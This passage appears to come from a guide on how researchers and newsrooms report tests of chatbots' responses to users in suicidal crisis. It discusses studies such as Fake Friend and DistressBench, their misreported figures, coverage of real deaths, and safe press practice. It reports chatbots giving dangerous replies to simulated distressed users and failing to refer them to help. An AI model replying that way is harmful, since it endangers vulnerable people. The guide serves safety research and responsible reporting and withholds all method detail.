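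The report attracted a lot of attention. According to The Independent, the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations, so at least one newsroom examined the evidence itself. In *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help*, the Jed Foundation, an American youth suicide prevention charity, used the findings to call for urgent action. OpenAI has since promised to alert parents to dangerous chats, but families were also suing the company, so it is hard to tell how much the report contributed.

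The numbers became less exact as they spread. The headline of Vilcarino's (2025) Education Week story, *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*, includes the claim that AI gave the researchers harmful advice half the time. The figure behind that claim, 53%, comes from the API runs, not from the teenagers' accounts, and also covers eating disorders and substance abuse. The Jed Foundation wrote that 1,200 prompts were tested, but there were 60 prompts with 20 replies each. The error may come from the original report, which has a heading about "1,200 prompts".

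Nobody can know whether *Fake Friend* would have spread as far without the letter, since the accounts for 13-year-olds, the lack of age checks and the 53% failure rate were newsworthy on their own. The organization can't withdraw the letter now, because at least one other website hosts a full copy of the report.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, was far more restrained with *DistressBench*. The paper reports harmful replies by category, and the company releases its 20 long adversarial transcripts only under research-use terms. Scale gave the results to TIME first, and Nix's story appeared on October 9, 2026, the same day as the post on Scale Labs, the company's research site. TIME's summary says that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. Failure to refer is the safest kind of finding to publish, and it received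 prominent coverage in a national magazine.

The problem this time was the 35.3% figure, which is the share of fully recognized crises where the model missed at least one step toward help that clinicians had specified. Scale AI's researchers examined 200 of these incomplete conversations and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Out of every 100 fully recognized crises, then, about 35 lacked some step, including about eight where the model named no crisis line or emergency service and about two where it offered no route to human help.

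Four days later, Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, turned this into a share of chatbots. The study tested 25 models, and all of them missed steps in some conversations. Voss's opening sentence says that in about 35% of test conversations, models recognized a suicidal user but didn't direct them to a hotline. Models recognized a crisis and missed a step in only about 24% of all conversations, and in most of those they did name a crisis line or emergency service. Voss also writes that the conversations "were not hypothetical", although clinicians had written every user's part.

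An error like this gives developers an easy way to dismiss a real finding and may persuade a frightened reader that help is harder to reach than it is, though it doesn't teach anyone a method. Scale AI's abstract included the necessary qualification in the sentence after the figure, but that was evidently too far away to prevent the error. "Two in 100 offered no route to another person" is much harder to misreport than a conditional percentage that is qualified in the next sentence.

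Offering the story to one outlet gives one reporter time to understand it, but other reporters then have to catch up. Testers can instead send the paper to several newsrooms under embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time.

mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026) suggests that a story doesn't need a shocking example, though editors may disagree. In this press release, the company announced that leading chatbots avoid harm but need to give more support in high-risk conversations. Axios covered the same results in *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), which explained that 50 clinicians had designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each and named the models that did best. The release began with the good news, which suits a company whose clients are AI labs, but Axios put the weakness in its headline.

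### Chat logs, court filings and blame

News about chatbot tests appears alongside stories about real deaths. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung et al., 2026) reviewed 71 articles in English and French, published from September 2025 to January 2026, about people who reportedly suffered a psychiatric crisis or died after using a chatbot. The articles covered only 36 cases. The researchers classed just over half of the headlines as alarmist (29) or moral panic (8), and the rest as neutral (16), expressing concern (10) or informational (8).

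They recorded the main type of evidence for 61 of the articles. It was chat logs or screenshots in 34, relatives' accounts in eight, lawsuits or complaints in seven, and a police or medical record in one. The abstract mistakenly calls some of these 61 articles "cases", though there were only 36 cases. Its 35 suicide deaths are therefore 35 articles about suicide deaths, some of them presumably about the same person. A hurried reporter could turn that figure into a claim that most people harmed by chatbots die.

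Of the 45 articles for which Chung and colleagues recorded whether there was legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. The researchers point out that litigation gives reporters a structured narrative, identifiable people, and documents such as complaints and chat transcripts.

A family's lawyers have to convince a court that the harm was serious, so they have good reason to quote the most disturbing parts of a chat log in their complaint. Complaints are generally public in the United States, and newspapers that report them accurately have strong protection against libel claims, but the quoted passages can still harm vulnerable readers.

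News coverage can add details to a carefully redacted test without the tester's involvement. McBain's study came out the day parents sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, and Live Science mentions the suit near the top of its story. The story describes the claim only in general terms, but another newsroom could have filled the gaps in the study with passages from the complaint.

To avoid helping spread harmful details from court filings, testers can leave lawsuits out of the press release and decline to confirm or explain a passage that a reporter reads to them from a filing. A tester serving as an expert witness can describe the model's replies by category in the public report and ask the lawyers to request that the judge seal the transcripts.

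Chat logs also encourage claims that a chatbot alone caused a death. In 45 of 61 articles, the main explanation was the AI system's behavior, and only four of all 71 explicitly mentioned another possible explanation. Most reporters were careful with their verbs, using "alleged" in 33 articles, "contributed to" in 14 and "caused" in five. None of those five relied mainly on a police or medical record. "Alleged" is accurate and protects the newspaper, but readers will probably remember the chatbot explanation if the article offers no other.

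A chat log can show that a chatbot encouraged someone, but not what the person would have done without that encouragement or what was happening away from the phone. A later test can't establish this either, because it involves a different user and usually a different version of the model. Courts can still hold the developer liable as one of several causes, so a family doesn't need to prove that the chatbot was the only cause, and a reporter doesn't need to imply that it was.

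Adding other causes can do harm too. A list of the dead person's diagnoses and troubles may read like the company's defense and reveal things the family wanted to keep private. It is safer to state that suicide has several causes and mention only the circumstances that relatives have chosen to discuss. NPR did this in its story about Laura Reiley's daughter, in which Reiley herself describes her daughter's sleeplessness, anxiety and depression in the months before she died. The headline is starker, saying that the daughter told no one about her agony except ChatGPT.

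### Preparing a safe story

The press release should be safe to print in full, because some newsrooms will do so. Others will take one sentence, so each sentence has to be safe and accurate by itself. A colleague can check this by reading the sentences in random order. Every percentage should have its denominator beside it. The helpline should go in the body, because editors short of space often cut from the bottom.

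Besides the basic facts, the release should give the test's main limitation and the developer's response. It should also explain that the researchers withheld details for readers' safety. Reporters who know this are less likely to suspect that the researchers are hiding a weak result. Reporters often don't write their own headlines, so the release can suggest two.

It helps to agree on answers to likely requests before journalists call. Everyone on the team needs the same list of answers, including the student who ran the tests and may be flattered to hear from a national newspaper.

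| What a reporter may want | What the tester can offer |
|---|---|
| The worst reply | Its severity level, the definition of that level, and an interview with the outside clinician who read it |
| The prompts, to try them out | A fresh run on the current version, with counts, or some harmless prompts |
| Confirmation that a reply named a particular method | The same refusal every time, whether or not the guess is right |
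| Proof that the replies exist | Supervised reading, after a written promise to publish no method detail |
| A comment on someone's death | The test's findings, and an explanation that they can't show why anyone died |

Testers have to refuse to comment on every guess about a method, because denying the wrong guesses and declining to comment on the right one would confirm it. Supervised reading takes time, but it lets a newsroom check the conversations for itself, as the Associated Press did with *Fake Friend*. Sending transcripts "for background" is riskier, since the reporter may forward them to an editor who never agreed to the conditions.

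A short briefing for reporters before the embargo ends can prevent many mistakes. The tester explains the numbers, and an adviser from a suicide-prevention charity explains which details to leave out and why. Reporters can try out a headline or sentence on the adviser, who may persuade them more easily than a researcher with a paper to promote. The adviser should have no financial tie to any of the developers and should be reachable on the day of publication, when editors rewrite stories.

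The tester should also supply images, because a newsroom that has none will look for a stock photograph. Pictures of someone alone in the dark with a phone are common, but they suggest hopelessness and invite readers to identify with the person. Even the web page of the review by Chung and colleagues opens with a teenager looking at a smartphone in a dimly lit room. A chart of the results or a picture of the product's settings page is duller but relevant. A generated portrait of the persona is particularly unsuitable because it gives an invented person a face.

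A social media post can be shared without the article, the helpline or the rest of the thread, so each post has to make sense and be safe on its own. The tester can post the finding and a link, but not a screenshot of the chat or a teaser about what the chatbot "actually said". Some people will try the test themselves and paste the results in the replies, so the tester should limit replies or post only when somebody has time to moderate them. The moderator also needs to know what to do if someone in crisis replies. If a newspaper prints details of a method, criticizing it publicly with a link or a screenshot exposes more people to those details.

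After publication, the tester should search for coverage for several days and deal with method detail first, then wrong or missing helplines, then wrong figures. The tester should send correction requests privately to the reporter and the editor. Each request should identify the passage without repeating it and include a replacement sentence they can paste in. It should also cover the headline, the picture caption and the summary shown in search results.

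Syndicated copies need separate correction requests, because a correction to the original may not reach them otherwise. The Los Angeles Times story *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) also ran on a Tucson newspaper's website, and a New York radio station carried NPR's story.

### One story, written twice

Suppose that a newspaper covers the invented test in which 12 of 200 conversations contained dangerous replies and 140 went well. Its first draft reads:

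> **Killer chatbot gave heartbroken Mia, 14, a suicide plan**
>
> It took [PRODUCT] just [NUMBER] minutes to offer Mia, whose boyfriend had left her, [METHOD DETAIL]. "[QUOTED REPLY]," it wrote. Mia is not real, but experts fear that thousands of children are getting the same advice from the app, which drove a teenager to his death last year.

Removing the method detail and the quotation would help, but much of the harm would remain. Readers meet Mia as a real girl and learn only in the third sentence that she isn't. Her breakup appears to explain everything, as the app does in the case of the real teenager. The number of minutes makes the replies sound easy to get, and nothing in the test supports "thousands of children". Nobody in the paragraph gets help or is offered any. A safer version could read:

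> **[PRODUCT] gave unsafe replies to simulated users in crisis, researchers find**
>
> [PRODUCT] gave dangerous replies in 12 of 200 conversations with simulated users who disclosed suicidal thoughts, researchers reported on [DATE]. In 140 conversations, it recognized the risk and pointed the user to help. The test does not show how often real users receive such replies. [DEVELOPER], which received the findings on [EARLIER DATE], said [RESPONSE]. Anyone having suicidal thoughts can contact [SERVICE] at [NUMBER]. [NAME], who once needed such help, describes below what it was like to ask for it.

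This is tougher on the company because it names the product, gives a figure the developer has to answer and shows how long the developer has known. An editor could fairly call it less gripping, though. A headline can also be sharp without describing the harmful reply. Parents learn from Chakarian's headline which safeguard failed and what it failed to do.

### What content warnings do

*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) pooled the results of 12 studies. People who saw a warning felt more anxious before the material appeared, then found it about as distressing as people who saw no warning. The warnings made no difference to how well people understood the material. These findings don't support the belief, common among newsrooms and researchers, that putting a warning above material like the first draft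 makes it safer.

Warnings either made no difference to whether people looked at the material or, in some circumstances, made them more likely to look. This is a problem for anyone who relies on warnings to turn vulnerable readers away. Curiosity may be part of the reason, since a vague warning suggests that something extraordinary follows.

These studies are a limited guide to reporting on suicide because they mostly measured how students and online volunteers felt after an upsetting passage, picture or film, not how people in a suicidal crisis behaved. A warning could help a small group of readers without changing the average. Some people also want to know what they are about to read, and telling them is considerate even if it doesn't reduce their distress.

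A useful warning names the subject specifically without revealing anything dangerous. For example, it could read, "This article discusses suicide. It contains no details of methods and no quotations from harmful chats." This lets readers decide whether to continue and gives curious readers less reason to search the text for such material. If the article does contain any, the newsroom should remove it.

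### What helpline notes do

Chung and colleagues found crisis resources in only 18 of the 71 articles (25%), even though suicide deaths were the most common outcome. Adding a helpline note is easy and there is no sign that it does harm, but there is little evidence that it helps. No trial seems to have isolated the effect of adding a note to a news article. The closest evidence is the rise in calls after Logic's song, but the number was the title of that hit, and the song told a story about someone who called. A note at the bottom of a web page is unlikely to have as large an effect.

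Someone should call or check the number in the helpline note on the day of publication, since services change. The note should match the audience, which is difficult when an American story runs in Ireland or New Zealand, so an international directory is a good second entry. It should also list the service's hours, whether it accepts texts and whether it is free. A sentence about what happens after someone gets in touch may help more than a third phone number, because people who have never called a crisis line may be afraid of what a call will lead to.

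Neither a warning nor a helpline makes method detail safe to print. A warning prepares readers for distress, but they can still remember and use the method. Someone looking for a method may even take the warning as a sign that they have found the right page. A helpline offers another course of action, but it doesn't erase what readers have learned, and it works only if they use it, perhaps just after the article has made self-harm easier.

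Axios noted that adding a hotline to a chatbot's harmful reply doesn't solve the problem. A newsroom that prints method detail can't defend itself by pointing to the helpline number below it, since it wouldn't accept that defense from the chatbot's developer.

### An account of coping that readers can use

Guidelines encourage stories of people who came through a crisis, and newsrooms often respond by adding one hopeful sentence near the end of an article. The Papageno trials don't support this practice, because their participants read a whole article or watched a whole video about someone's crisis and recovery. There is no comparable evidence for a closing remark that "help is available", especially below a quoted farewell letter.

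To be useful, the account has to include something that a reader in the same state could do. It can describe whom the person told, how they began the conversation, what the other person did, and what the following weeks were like. It should also include setbacks, because a reader who has already tried to get help once may otherwise conclude that only other people recover. The crisis itself needs only a sentence or two, with no mention of a method.

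It should also have a real connection to the finding. If the test showed that a chatbot failed to refer people to human help, the best account may come from someone who confided in a chatbot and later told a friend or a doctor. With placeholders, an outline might look like this:

> [NAME] had been writing to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts for [PERIOD] before telling [PERSON]. [NAME] explains what made it possible to speak, what [PERSON] said and did, what support followed, and what [NAME] does now when the thoughts return.

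If the chatbot persuaded the person to seek help, the story should include that, even if it is awkward in a report about failures. Including this detail will make the whole article more believable to readers who rely on a chatbot, and it may give them a reason to seek help themselves.

The tester can't produce such an account on the day of publication. A charity that already supports people who speak publicly can help find someone weeks in advance, and the release can then include two or three approved paragraphs and a contact at the charity. If nobody suitable is available, the release can instead include a clinician's practical advice on how to respond to a friend in crisis, though the evidence for this is weaker.

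In the rewritten story, the person appears in the opening paragraph. Their full account can come right after the findings, before the developer's arguments about methodology, so that it is protected from cuts and reaches people who stop halfway. The person should see the headline, picture and surrounding text before agreeing to appear, and should be able to withdraw until the story runs.
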